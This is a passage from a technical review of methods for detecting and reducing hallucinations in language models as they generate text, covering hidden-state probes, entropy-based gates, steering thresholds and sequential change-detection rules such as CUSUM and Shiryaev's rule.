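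Since the error in a marked phrase like "born in 2002" may lie only in the final "02", a probe trained to score every token highly would learn to distrust "born in". Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two losses, where a loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce:

loss = (1 − ω) × token loss + ω × span-maximum loss

The penalty for an item with score s is −ln s if the item is hallucinated and −ln(1 − s) if it is supported. The token loss applies this penalty to every token, with ten times the weight for tokens inside a marked item. The span-maximum loss applies it only to the highest score in each item.

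Suppose the four tokens of "born in 2002" score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. If the date is invented, the average penalty per token is 1.58, but the span-maximum penalty is only 0.11 because it depends only on the highest score. If the date is correct, the span-maximum penalty is 2.30, and training pushes the 0.9 down. The weight on the span-maximum penalty, ω, rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe first learns from every token and later mainly from the highest-scoring token in each span.

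Obeso and colleagues trained a plain linear probe and a version with adapters, small sets of extra weights inserted into the model's own layers. The AUROC figures for Llama-3.3-70B were:

| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
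| Short trivia answers (TriviaQA) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematical solutions (MATH) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The training data contained no medical or mathematical prompts from these two tests, so the probes generalized beyond the topics they were trained on. Their lead was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, where token entropy did slightly better than the linear probe on trivia (0.94 against 0.92) and semantic entropy matched the probe on mathematics (0.85 each). The clearest gain is on long answers, where the alternatives are weakest. Easily obtained labels from short questions aren't enough to achieve that gain, since probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

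Adapters improve the probe but also change the model's output, which a linear probe alone does not do. Obeso and colleagues limited this effect by penalizing changes to the model's next-token probabilities. With a moderate penalty, the probe on the adapted Llama-3.1-8B still had an AUROC of 0.89. A judge model preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's 52.8% of the time, so there was no sign of a loss in quality.

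The probes also worked on text from other models. Obeso and colleagues ran one model's answers through a second model and applied the second model's probe to its hidden states. AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the second model's own text. This is consistent with the poor transfer of the log-probability detector, because Shapiro and colleagues applied that detector to a new model's signals, while Obeso and colleagues changed only the text.

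In one trial, the system replaced risky answers with "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B without the detector attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lowering the detector's threshold raised accuracy on the remaining answers, but Obeso and colleagues estimate that a meaningful reduction in hallucination also removes about half of the correct answers. Out of 100 questions, the model would then get about 12 right, compared with at most 24 without the detector.

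### How label errors limit a threshold

All these results depend on the labels, which Obeso and colleagues checked in two ways. First, a person independently labelled 50 items and agreed with the automatic labels on 84% of them. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%. Second, in the test on Wikipedia passages, the automatic labeller found 80.6% of 904 planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

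Labelling errors at these rates would make even a perfect detector look poor. In a test of 1,000 names and dates, 200 of them invented, the labeller would mark 161 of the invented items as hallucinated, along with 126 of the 800 correct ones. A perfect detector would flag exactly the 200 invented items, but its recall measured against the labels would be only 56% (161 of 287), and 39 of its correct flags would be counted as false alarms.

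The labeller's mistakes also push the threshold too high. Suppose an engineer wants to flag at most 1% of correct items. The labeller has marked 713 items as correct, so only seven of them may score above the threshold. But 39 of the 713 are real hallucinations, and the engineer has to set the threshold high enough that at least 32 of these fall below it. The detector then misses other hallucinations with similar scores. More labels from the same labeller won't fix this, because they will contain the same kinds of mistake.

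Obeso and colleagues' best probe had a recall of 72% at a false-alarm rate of 10%, which is better than the perfect detector in this example. This may be because invented items are more common in the real test than in the example, or because the labeller does better on real answers than on planted errors. The probe may also have learned some of the labeller's mistakes, which would raise its measured performance without making it more useful.

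### Attention patterns

Attention weights are most informative when an answer should rest on a document or an image. When the user supplies no source, there is no obvious set of tokens the model should attend to. Even with a source, attention weights can't show that the model used it correctly, because a model may attend to the right sentence and still write 20 weeks where the source gives 24.

Results depend heavily on how a method summarises the attention weights. Shapiro and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.58 on the RAGTruth collection for the attention version of LLM-Check, which computes summary statistics, against 0.71 for their own detector. TOHA, which treats the weights as a graph connecting the tokens, does better on three other collections. It scores 0.84 and 0.87 on two sets of questions about supplied passages but only 0.65 on news summaries, compared with 0.78, 0.55 and 0.47 for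 semantic entropy. Shapiro and colleagues took these figures from another paper, so small differences in set-up may affect the ranking.

Reading attention weights also requires access to the model's internals, and common fast implementations never store the full set, so a detector that needs them may have to use slower code. Hidden states are easier to read and have stronger evidence supporting their use, at least for detecting invented names and dates.

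### Confident hallucinations

Entropy, log-probability and disagreement all measure uncertainty, so they miss hallucinations the model produces confidently. If the model in the earlier example had given "62" a probability of 0.97, the entropy at that token would have been about 0.15, and most resampled answers would have repeated the year.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, measured how often this happens even when the model can produce the right answer. They selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six and asked them again with differently worded prompts. Between 3% and 14% of the new answers were wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

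Simhi and colleagues then chose the certainty threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 9% and 43% of the wrong answers still scored above it, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), which uses a very similar test, reports 10% to 40%. These are shares of the errors on questions the model could answer, not rates for hallucination in general. The answers were at most five tokens long.

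Training Mistral to follow instructions raised the first-token probabilities of its hallucinations. About a fifth of them had a probability of 0.5 or more before this training, and about a fifth had 0.9 or more after it. A threshold set on the original model would therefore miss many more errors in the instruction-trained version, which is the one people use.

Pawar and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, and counted all hallucinated answers. They drew ten answers to most questions and grouped them by the similarity of their embeddings. For 39% to 99% of the questions with a hallucinated answer, depending on the dataset, all the answers fell into one group, so semantic entropy was zero. Token uncertainty helped with some of these, but in 21% to 56% of these cases it was lower than for the typical correct answer.

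The 99% comes from a set of financial summaries with similar names and figures, so between about 21% and 55% of the hallucinations in that set showed neither disagreement nor unusual token uncertainty.

Part of the 99% probably comes from the grouping rather than from identical answers. Two summaries that differ in a single figure have very similar embeddings, so the method groups them together. A measure that uses the exact degree of similarity instead of groups kept such differences and reached an AUROC of 0.75 on GPT-5.4's summaries, while standard semantic entropy was at chance with 0.49.

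Probes do better than uncertainty-based methods on confident errors, though they don't eliminate them. Simhi and colleagues used several methods to decide when a model should abstain. Those based on uncertainty did well overall but much worse on confident hallucinations, while a linear probe did only slightly worse on them. The model could produce the right answer in these cases, so its hidden states may have contained evidence of the conflict between that answer and the one it gave. We have less reason to expect such evidence when a model has learned a false fact.

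### What an API leaves available

A system that reaches a model only through an API can't read the model's hidden states or attention weights, but it can always ask the question again and compare the answers. Some APIs also return log-probabilities with each token, and a system that delays the display slightly can act on them before the reader sees the text. It can't calculate the exact entropy, because it receives only the top few candidates.

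A token-based score can detect errors better when it uses several candidates for each token. One question in Pawar and colleagues' tests had the answer December 15, 2022, but the model gave the right day with the year 2021. An error like this hardly changes the meaning of the sentence, but a second candidate for the year may be almost as probable as the chosen one. On that set of finance and law questions, the score's AUROC rose from 0.62 with one candidate to 0.72 with three. GPT-5.4 returned only one candidate, so the calculated entropy was zero at every token, leaving only the chosen token's log-probability and its variation across answers.

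Pawar and colleagues also trained a classifier that combines token uncertainty with disagreement. It was within 0.05 AUROC of the best method in 20 of 26 combinations of model and dataset. The classifier needs labelled examples from the same kind of task and, by default, ten answers per question, so it is better suited to checking an answer before release than to monitoring each token.

Another option is to run the text through a separate open model and read that model's hidden states. The transfer results of Obeso and colleagues suggest that this could work token by token if the operator has the compute to run both models at once, but they tested it only among open models of up to 70 billion parameters. All their probes did worse on text from larger models, possibly because some of a larger model's correct statements rely on facts that a smaller model has not learned. If so, a probe on a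 small open model would raise more false alarms on text from the strongest commercial models.

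## Rules that judge each step by a fixed or moving threshold

The simplest decision rule raises an alarm whenever the current score exceeds a constant. It ignores earlier scores, so the alarm can switch on and off as the score fluctuates from token to token. The table shows how three rules respond to ten made-up scores from an answer that is hallucinated from step 5 to step 9.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
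|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Fixed threshold | – | on | – | – | on | – | on | – | on | – |
| Average of last three scores | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Fixed threshold on the average | – | – | – | – | – | – | on | on | on | – |
| Separate on and off thresholds | – | – | – | – | on | on | on | on | on | – |

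The fixed rule, with a threshold of 0.5, switches on four times in ten steps, including a false alarm at step 2, and is off at two of the five hallucinated steps. If the alarm only marks words for the reader, the highlighting is patchy. If it triggers a correction such as steering or contrastive decoding, the model alternates between two ways of choosing tokens in the middle of a phrase.

The next rule compares the average of the last three scores with the same threshold. It ignores the isolated 0.6 and doesn't switch on and off repeatedly, but it starts flagging two steps late, at step 7, and could miss an error that lasts only one token.

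The last rule uses hysteresis, which means that its threshold for switching on is higher than its threshold for switching off. It switches on above 0.65 and off below 0.35, and between the two it stays as it was. It covers exactly the hallucinated steps in this example, but only because of these particular scores. If step 2 had scored 0.7 and steps 3 and 4 had scored 0.4, the rule would have been on for all three of those faithful steps. Hu and colleagues combine both remedies in their gate for image descriptions, which scores a window of recent tokens and has separate thresholds for switching on and off.

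### Where to put a constant threshold

*See Only When Needed* (Lei, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applies a fixed entropy threshold to models that describe images. At each late layer, the method converts the hidden state into next-token probabilities, as if the model ended there, and computes their entropy. If the entropy exceeds the threshold, the next layer gives more attention to the parts of the image that best match the current token. In one of the paper's examples, the entropy was above the threshold at layers 26, 27, 29 and 30 but not at layer 28, so the correction turned off and back on within a single token.

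On yes-or-no questions about objects, a threshold of 0.1 gave higher accuracy than 0.05 or 0.15. A lower threshold triggers the correction on easy tokens, and a higher one skips tokens the model is uncertain about. The example with the flickering correction uses a threshold of 0.2 on a different set of questions, which suggests that one value doesn't suit every task. The gate also misses confident errors. In one example, the model mentioned a plane that wasn't in the image, but its entropy stayed below the threshold at the layers examined.

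In LLaVA-1.5 descriptions of up to 128 tokens, the attention correction by Lei and colleagues reduced the share that mention at least one object absent from the image (C_S) from 56.6% to 43.6%. A method that increases attention to the whole image at every step reduced it only to 54.8%. The correction by Lei and colleagues also selects which parts of the image to emphasise, so this comparison doesn't show that timing made the difference.

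A threshold such as 0.1 that was chosen for one score and model means little for another, so engineers often set the threshold as a percentile of scores on labeled cases. If it is the 80th percentile of scores from correct steps, about 20% of similar correct steps will exceed it, although the reliability of that estimate depends on the calibration data.

Setting the threshold as a percentile makes it easier to interpret but doesn't make a weak score more informative. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes a gate that steers the answer to a question if a probe's score exceeds the 90th percentile of scores for a reference group of questions. Because the gate chooses between a steered and an unsteered answer to the whole question, saved answers were enough to calculate the effect of other thresholds. For a LLaMA model, every threshold loose enough to keep 80% of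 the benefit of steering also kept more than half of its harm to the reference group.

### A threshold that moves with uncertainty

Alvi and colleagues' Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification (EGDR) adds a moving threshold to their fixed steering gate for image descriptions. The gate's score, which they call risk, is the negative cosine similarity between the hidden state and the steering direction, so it is −1 when the two point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions.

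The base threshold, τ, is the 80th percentile of risk on correct yes-or-no answers, which is −0.094 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. EGDR lowers this threshold when the model was uncertain at the previous step, as measured by entropy. It uses the previous step's entropy because the decision whether to steer comes before the model computes the current probabilities.

Alvi and colleagues first divide the entropy by its largest possible value, which puts it between 0 and 1. In the states where the model settles on a short answer, the 10th percentile of this normalized entropy is 0.008 and the 90th is 0.059. EGDR rescales the entropy to that range and then adjusts the threshold:

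e = (previous step's entropy − 0.008) / (0.059 − 0.008), limited to values from 0 to 1

effective threshold = τ − w × e × |τ|

The weight w sets how strongly uncertainty lowers the threshold. Suppose w is 1 and the previous step's normalized entropy was 0.0335, halfway through the range, so e is 0.5. The effective threshold is then −0.094 − 0.5 × 0.094 = −0.141, so the gate opens more easily.

The more familiar formula τ × (1 − w × e) gives the same result when τ is positive. Here τ is negative, so the formula raises the threshold from −0.094 to −0.094 × 0.5 = −0.047. A state with a risk of −0.06 would open both the fixed gate, whose threshold is −0.094, and EGDR's gate. Under the familiar formula, the gate would stay closed just when the model was uncertain. The absolute value in EGDR's formula prevents this mistake, which is easy to make because cosine-based thresholds are often negative.

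In practice, EGDR mostly switches between two thresholds, although its formula allows the threshold to vary smoothly. In long descriptions, 71.6% of steps have an entropy above 0.059, which sets e to its maximum of 1. The main experiments used a weight of 0.5, so the threshold at those steps was again −0.141.

The threshold also reacts one token late because it depends on the previous step's entropy. Suppose the model gives "fork" and "carrot" similar probabilities and outputs "fork". The high entropy at that step lowers the threshold only for the next token, after the model has already named the object. The lower threshold can still help if uncertainty continues over several tokens or if the object's name has more than one token.

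The first token has no previous entropy, so e is 0 and EGDR uses the base threshold. The moving threshold therefore doesn't improve one-word answers. When Alvi and colleagues varied the weight on yes-or-no questions, the share of steps with an open gate ranged from 20.8% to 75.8%, but accuracy at the first token didn't change.

### Separating timing from the amount of intervention

Lowering a threshold changes when the gate opens and makes it open more often. In long descriptions, the base threshold opened the gate at 21% of steps, and EGDR opened it at 58%. If EGDR's descriptions contain fewer hallucinations, that could be because it intervenes at better moments or because it intervenes nearly three times as often.

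A control with a matched firing rate distinguishes the two. Alvi and colleagues lowered the fixed threshold from the 80th to the 45th percentile, at which point the gate opened at 58.2% of steps. The direction and strength of the steering stayed the same. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B were as follows, where C_I is the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image:

| Rule | Firing rate | C_S | C_I |
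|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0% | 53.0% | 15.3% |
| Fixed threshold, 80th percentile | 21.0% | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Fixed threshold, 45th percentile | 58.2% | 30.5% | 14.0% |
| EGDR, weight 0.25 | 38.1% | 30.5% | 13.9% |
| EGDR, weight 0.5 | 58.0% | 29.0% | 13.6% |
| EGDR, weight 1 | 71.3% | 29.5% | 13.8% |

With a weight of 0.5, EGDR reduced C_S by 24 points. The ordinary fixed gate accounts for 21 of those points, the higher firing rate for 1.5, and the entropy-based timing for only 1.5. Timing accounts for 0.4 of the 1.7-point reduction in C_I. The better timing can also be used to intervene less. With a weight of 0.25, EGDR did as well as the matched fixed gate with about a third fewer interventions.

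Alvi and colleagues call the gain over the matched control modest and say its stability remains to be established. They give no confidence intervals. They describe each figure as an average over ten sets of 500 images, which could be any multiple of 0.02, but every C_S they report is a multiple of 0.5. A single set of 200 images would produce that pattern, and a gain of 1.5 points would then be a difference of three descriptions. The evidence for timing may therefore be weaker than it looks, unless the figures have been rounded.

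EGDR's advantage over the ordinary fixed gate grew with description length, from 0.5 points of C_S at 64 tokens to 1.5 at 128 and 3.0 at 512. Alvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the threshold needs several steps to have an effect. But EGDR also intervenes more often than the fixed gate, and the effect of those extra interventions could also grow with length. A matched control at each length would be needed to tell how much of the growth comes from timing.

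Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) base all of *Right Token, Right Time* on a matched comparison, in which every gate is allowed to steer the same share of tokens. They steered two language models away from toxic text or towards fear or sadness. They tuned each gate with steering switched on, because each intervention changes the later hidden states and therefore how often the gate opens, and then checked the actual rates on the test prompts. They also included a gate that opens at random, which a study needs to test whether choosing moments by a score works better than chance.

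At the smallest budgets, gates that steered the tokens least aligned with the target behaviour had two to three times the effect of the random gate. Gates based on entropy did little better than chance. The gates differed less as the budget grew, because at large budgets they all steer nearly every token. On the emotion targets, one gate achieved about 90% of the effect of constant steering while steering about half the tokens. At EGDR's firing rate of 58%, better timing may also help little.

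Timing also affected fluency, as measured by perplexity (lower is more fluent). Constant steering away from toxicity raised the perplexity of answers to ordinary instructions from 23.0 to 41.2. When the gates steered half the tokens, perplexity was 30.2 with random timing, 28.1 with timing based on high entropy, and 23.9 with the best gate. That gate uses a running average of how far recent tokens have strayed from the target, so a long drift raises the chance of steering more than a single bad token does.

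These results concern tone rather than truth. Fear or toxicity can spread over a whole passage, while a hallucination may depend on one name or number, so entropy could be more useful for hallucination than it was here. Still, Alvi and colleagues' fixed gate uses almost the same signal as the alignment gates that worked, which is consistent with most of EGDR's benefit coming from the fixed gate.

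### Disagreement between layers

A gate can also respond to changes in the model's token probabilities from layer to layer. *HTDC* (Liu, 2026) calls this hesitation and uses it in models that describe images. The method converts the hidden states at several late layers into probabilities for a small set of likely tokens, then compares each change between layers with a running average of the changes so far.

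Suppose the candidates are "cup" and "bowl". If the probability of "cup" rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8, hesitation is low because the changes all go in the same direction, even if one change is large. Hesitation is high if the preference goes back and forth, because the changes then go in opposite directions. The final score combines the average hesitation with the share of layers where hesitation is especially high.

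When the score exceeds a threshold, the system runs the model twice more, once with a degraded image and once with the content of the question removed. It then favours tokens whose scores fall in these extra runs, since they depend on the image or the question. The correction applies only above the threshold and becomes stronger as hesitation increases. Liu also uses what he calls a hysteresis margin, which lets the corrected choice replace the original only if it leads by more than a small amount. This margin compares candidate answers rather than steps in time.

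On a set of yes-or-no questions about images, the gate opened at 5.3% of steps, so the model ran about 1.11 times per token on average. Each token took 17% longer than normal, compared with 178% longer when contrastive decoding was used at every step. The saving may be smaller for long descriptions, which contain more uncertain steps, but Liu doesn't report how often the gate opens for them.

For image descriptions from LLaVA-1.5, the method reduced C_S from 18.2% to 11.6% and C_I from 6.2% to 4.7%, but the descriptions mentioned 58.2% of the objects present, down from 61.9%. In a separate comparison, applying the correction at every step gave the fewest hallucinations, but the descriptions mentioned 57.2% of the objects, against 59.2% with the gate. The gate uses much less computation and preserves slightly more content, but it allows some additional hallucinations. Liu didn't compare it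 with a random gate that opens equally often, so it isn't clear how well hesitation identifies the steps that need correction.

### Adjusting by degrees

Some methods change the decoding a little at every step instead of using a gate. *REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) does this for ordinary text with nucleus sampling, a common decoding procedure that keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability p, and picks one of them at random. A low p excludes many wrong tokens but makes the text more repetitive, so the method lowers p when hallucination seems likely and raises it otherwise.

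Entropy alone can't distinguish a model that doesn't know who wrote a film's screenplay from one that is starting a new sentence, where many words would be fine. REAL sampling tries to tell these situations apart by estimating how uncertain an infinitely large model would be. Chang and colleagues measured entropy in models of different sizes from the same family, and trained a small model of 70 million parameters to predict how it falls as size increases. The cutoff depends on the gap between the two entropies:

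p = exp(−(predicted entropy of the model − predicted entropy of an infinitely large model) / T)

T controls the balance between accuracy and variety. Suppose T is 2 and the model's entropy is 2.0 in both situations. For the screenwriter, an infinitely large model might have an entropy of 0.5, which gives a p of 0.47. At the start of the sentence, the infinitely large model might have an entropy of 1.9, which gives a p of 0.95. EGDR treats both situations the same because it uses only the model's own entropy.

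The small model can't store how many screenwriters each film had, but it can learn that entropy should be low where a specific name is due. Results got worse when Chang and colleagues removed the estimate for an infinitely large model, and worse still when the rule used the large model's actual entropy. On 100 prompts, people preferred REAL sampling to ordinary nucleus sampling overall, by 29.5% to 17% with the rest tied. Its lead on factual accuracy alone, 26% to 20.5%, was not statistically significant. Generation with REAL sampling took about 11% longer.

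Chang and colleagues also prove that the method excludes every false token if T is 1, the entropy estimates are perfect and the most likely tokens are true. But the human comparison used a T of 2. At that setting, if true tokens made up 25% of the probability, the proof would only guarantee a cutoff of at most 50%, which could let in false ones. The proof also doesn't cover confident errors, because it assumes that the most likely tokens are true, and lowering p can't remove a false token that the model ranks first.

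### Waiting before switching again

A rule can also prevent flicker by requiring a minimum time between switches. LEAD, which Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Thinking in Uncertainty*, does this for models that reason about images step by step. Normally, the model picks a token and uses the numbers that represent it as the next input. In LEAD's latent mode, the next input is instead an average of the numbers for all tokens, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If "because" and "however" are both likely, the input contains some of each.

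LEAD switches the model to latent mode when entropy rises above a reference value, and back to normal mode when entropy falls below it. Each switch resets the reference to the current entropy. For example, if the reference is 0.8 and the model enters latent mode at an entropy of 1.2, the reference becomes 1.2. If the next token has an entropy of 1.0, the model returns to normal mode and the reference becomes 1.0. The model must then stay in normal mode for a minimum number of tokens, because otherwise a token with an entropy of 1.1 could immediately switch it back to latent mode.

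The waiting time applies only to entering latent mode, so the model can always leave it immediately. Xu and colleagues got the best results with a minimum wait of 128 tokens. Shorter waits allowed too many switches, and longer ones left too little latent reasoning. They also limit the model to five switches, after which it has to stop reasoning and give its answer.

On MMHalu, a hallucination test scored from 0 to 6, LEAD raised R1-Onevision-7B's score from 3.52 to 3.80. The moving reference also did better than the fixed entropy thresholds Xu and colleagues tried. But LEAD also adds a signal meant to direct the model back to the image each time latent mode begins. Without that signal, the score was 3.59, so switching modes alone accounts for a quarter of the improvement.

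## Rules that add up evidence over tokens

A rule applied to each token separately can miss an error that shows only weakly at each token. Suppose a model invents a childhood for the subject of a biography, and ten tokens in a row score about 0.6 when the threshold is 0.7. None triggers an alarm, even though such a run might almost never occur in a correct passage. A moving average helps, but the engineer has to choose its length without knowing how long the error will last. The alternative is to convert each score into a measure of evidence and keep a running total.

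This method comes from factory inspection. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces it to Shewhart's control chart, which compares each new measurement of a process with fixed limits. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements so that inspectors would notice small faults sooner. Itkin applies Page's idea to the tokens of a single answer. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends similar alarms for changes across many queries.

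### The problem of quickest detection

The theory assumes that scores follow one probability law, f₀, on faithful tokens and another, f₁, from the onset of the hallucination. Both laws are known, but the onset is not. The rule processes the scores one at a time and can use only those received so far. Statisticians call the moment of its alarm a stopping time.

Detection delay and average run length to false alarm measure how well a rule works. The average run length is the mean number of hallucination-free tokens before the rule raises an alarm. A good rule has a long run length and a short delay, but changing the threshold improves one and worsens the other.

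*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with simulated measurements whose average rises at observation 500 by a tenth of their standard deviation. The change is invisible in a plot of the data. With a limit of 2, Page's rule detected it 60 observations after it occurred. A limit of 1 would have detected it sooner but would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

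The delay also depends on when the change comes and on the scores just before it. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, therefore looked for rules that do well in the worst case. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, the best rule is the one with the shortest expected delay under the worst possible onset and earlier scores, among all rules with an average run length of at least γ tokens.

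### CUSUM

Page's rule is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It starts by converting each score into a log-likelihood ratio:

ℓ = ln(probability of this score on a hallucinated token / probability of this score on a faithful token)

Suppose 15% of hallucinated tokens score around 0.8, but only 3% of faithful tokens do. A score of 0.8 is then five times as likely after the onset as before it, and ℓ is ln 5, or about 1.6. A score that is more common on faithful tokens gives a negative ℓ. On average, ℓ is negative before the onset and positive after it.

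If the scores are independent and the hallucination began at token k, the evidence for it is the sum of ℓ from token k to the present. The rule doesn't know k, so it tries every possible start and keeps the largest sum. There is no need to store all these sums, because a start that has produced a negative total can never be the best one. The whole calculation reduces to one line:

sum at token t = max(0, sum at token t − 1 + ℓ at token t)

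The rule raises an alarm when the sum reaches a limit. In the following example the hallucination begins at token 3 and the limit is 4.6.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood ratio | −0.5 | −0.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| CUSUM | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 5.1 |

The alarm comes at token 6, the fourth hallucinated token, so the detection delay is three tokens. No single token would have raised the alarm by itself, since the largest ratio is 1.6.

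The reset at zero keeps a long correct passage from hiding a later error. Without the reset, the sum at token 6 would be 4.3, just below the limit. If the biography had also begun with 59 correct tokens at −0.5 each, the sum would have started from about −30, and the rule would have needed more than 20 further tokens to make up the difference.

The last reset also gives an estimate of where the hallucination started. Here the sum was last zero at token 2, so the most likely start is token 3. A system that deletes the error and tries again could use this estimate to decide how far back to go.

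CUSUM takes f₀ from other answers, so it can also detect an answer that is hallucinated from its first token. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that an onset at the first token is CUSUM's worst case, because the sum starts at zero. With a later onset, the sum may already be above zero when the hallucination starts.

The limit of 4.6 comes from the false-alarm requirement. A limit of ln γ guarantees an average run length of at least γ tokens, and ln 100 is about 4.6. Lorden showed that CUSUM's worst-case delay, as he defined it, approaches the best possible as γ grows. Moustakides (1986) showed in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that CUSUM is exactly optimal by the same measure, even when γ isn't large.

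These proofs assume that the scores are independent, that their distributions before and after the change are known, and that the change lasts. Hallucinations fit these assumptions poorly. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, engineers have to estimate both distributions from labelled text, and a hallucinated passage ends after about 11 tokens on average.

The evidence may also arrive unevenly. Snel and Oh's results suggest that entropy alone would add little to a sum after the first hallucinated token, so a fixed threshold on each token may do better. Shewhart's chart applies such a threshold to the latest likelihood ratio. Xie and colleagues note that, for a given false-alarm rate, it maximises the chance of detecting a change at the moment it occurs. That is the right goal for an error that lasts a single token, such as a wrong year.

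### A running probability that the change has happened

CUSUM requires no assumption about how common hallucinations are. Shiryaev's 1963 rule uses that information to keep a running probability that a hallucination has already begun. Karunamuni and Zhang summarise his result in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*: if the chance of a change is the same at every step, the best rule stops as soon as this probability exceeds a fixed level.

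The update at each token has two steps. Let p be the current probability that the onset has occurred, ρ the chance of an onset at any given token, and L the likelihood ratio of the new score, so that L = e^ℓ. The rule first allows for an onset at the new token and then applies Bayes' theorem:

q = p + (1 − p) × ρ

new p = q × L / (q × L + 1 − q)

Itkin's estimate for ρ on RAGTruth is 0.0044. With that value, the scores in the example give probabilities of 0.3%, 0.5%, 3%, 15%, 32% and 65%. A rule that stops at 50% would raise its alarm at token 6, as CUSUM does. One that stops at 90% would need more evidence.

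This rule can adjust to how often hallucinations start in each task. The implied chance of onset in RAGTruth was about 0.0029 per token for answers to questions and 0.0073 for business descriptions. With these rates, the same six scores would give a final probability of 55% in an answer to a question and 76% in a business description. CUSUM would treat the two identically unless the engineer set a separate limit for each task.

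If the stopping level is 90% and the rule's assumptions hold, at least 90% of its alarms come after an onset. Veeravalli and Banerjee checked this kind of guarantee in simulations where the average of the measurements rose by one standard deviation and the chance of a change was 1% per step. Stopping at 80% made 12% of the alarms premature, with an average delay of 6.9 steps. Stopping at 99% reduced premature alarms to 0.6% but raised the average delay to 13.9 steps.

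The weakness is that a wrong ρ makes the probabilities wrong. If a new model hallucinates half as often as the one that supplied ρ, the rule will overstate the risk at every token. A related method, the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, avoids choosing ρ. It adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starts, whereas CUSUM keeps only the best start:

total at token t = (1 + total at token t − 1) × L at token t

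An alarm level of 100 guarantees an average run length of at least 100 tokens. In the example, the total reaches 103 at token 5, one token before CUSUM's alarm. This doesn't show that this rule is generally faster than CUSUM, because the guarantee is only a minimum and the two rules may have different actual average run lengths.

### How fast any rule could react

Lorden's work also leads to a limit on the speed of every possible rule:

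expected delay ≥ about ln γ / D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two laws. It equals the average of ℓ on hallucinated tokens, which is the average evidence each of them provides, measured in nats. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A rule that may raise a false alarm only once in γ tokens must collect about ln γ nats before it stops, and each hallucinated token adds D nats on average.

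Itkin estimated D at 3.5 nats for 33 signals per token in RAGTruth. The signals include text statistics, measures of whether the source supports the text, and the model's log-probabilities. For one false alarm per 100 tokens, the bound is therefore ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

This figure is only a rough guide. The bound is asymptotic, so it becomes exact only as false alarms become extremely rare, and one per 100 tokens is not rare. For comparison, Veeravalli and Banerjee's asymptotic formula for Shiryaev's rule overstated the simulated delay by 49% at their loosest setting and by 9% at their strictest. The way of counting delay also matters, because Lorden counted an alarm at the onset as a delay of one token while Itkin counts it as zero, a difference nearly as large as the whole bound.

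D is uncertain too. To get 3.5 nats, Itkin assumed that each of the 33 signals follows a bell curve and is independent of the others. A method without the bell-curve assumption gave 2.8 nats, which raises the bound to 1.6 tokens. Itkin also points out that some signals summarise several tokens, so neighbouring tokens repeat some evidence. The true bound is therefore higher than 1.3 tokens.

If hallucinated tokens supplied an average of 3.5 nats of evidence each, every one would multiply the odds of a hallucination by 33 on average. A detector with that much usable evidence would almost never need more than two or three tokens. None of the detectors Itkin built came close to this.

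### What practical detectors achieved

Itkin compared five detectors on the test part of RAGTruth. All five read the same signals and only the text so far:

- A logistic regression scores each token as a weighted sum of its signals.
- Boosted trees also score each token separately, but can take account of combinations of signals.
- A simple CUSUM uses the bell-curve laws from the estimate of D.
- A recurrent network has a fixed threshold on its output.
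- The same network's output also goes into a CUSUM.

For the last detector, Itkin converted the network's probability of hallucination to log-odds and subtracted the midpoint between the average for faithful tokens and the average for hallucinated tokens. A typical faithful token then lowers the sum, and a typical hallucinated one raises it.

A fair comparison requires equal false-alarm levels, because a lower threshold makes any detector faster. Itkin therefore ran the detectors over the clean answers as one continuous stream and chose thresholds that gave each the same average run length. The results for one false alarm per 100 tokens were:

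| Detector | Mean delay when it caught the onset | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 30.8 tokens | 0.31 |
| Boosted trees | 17.9 tokens | 0.40 |
| Simple CUSUM | about 41 tokens | not reported |
| Recurrent network, fixed threshold | 13.4 tokens | 0.30 |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 0.24 |

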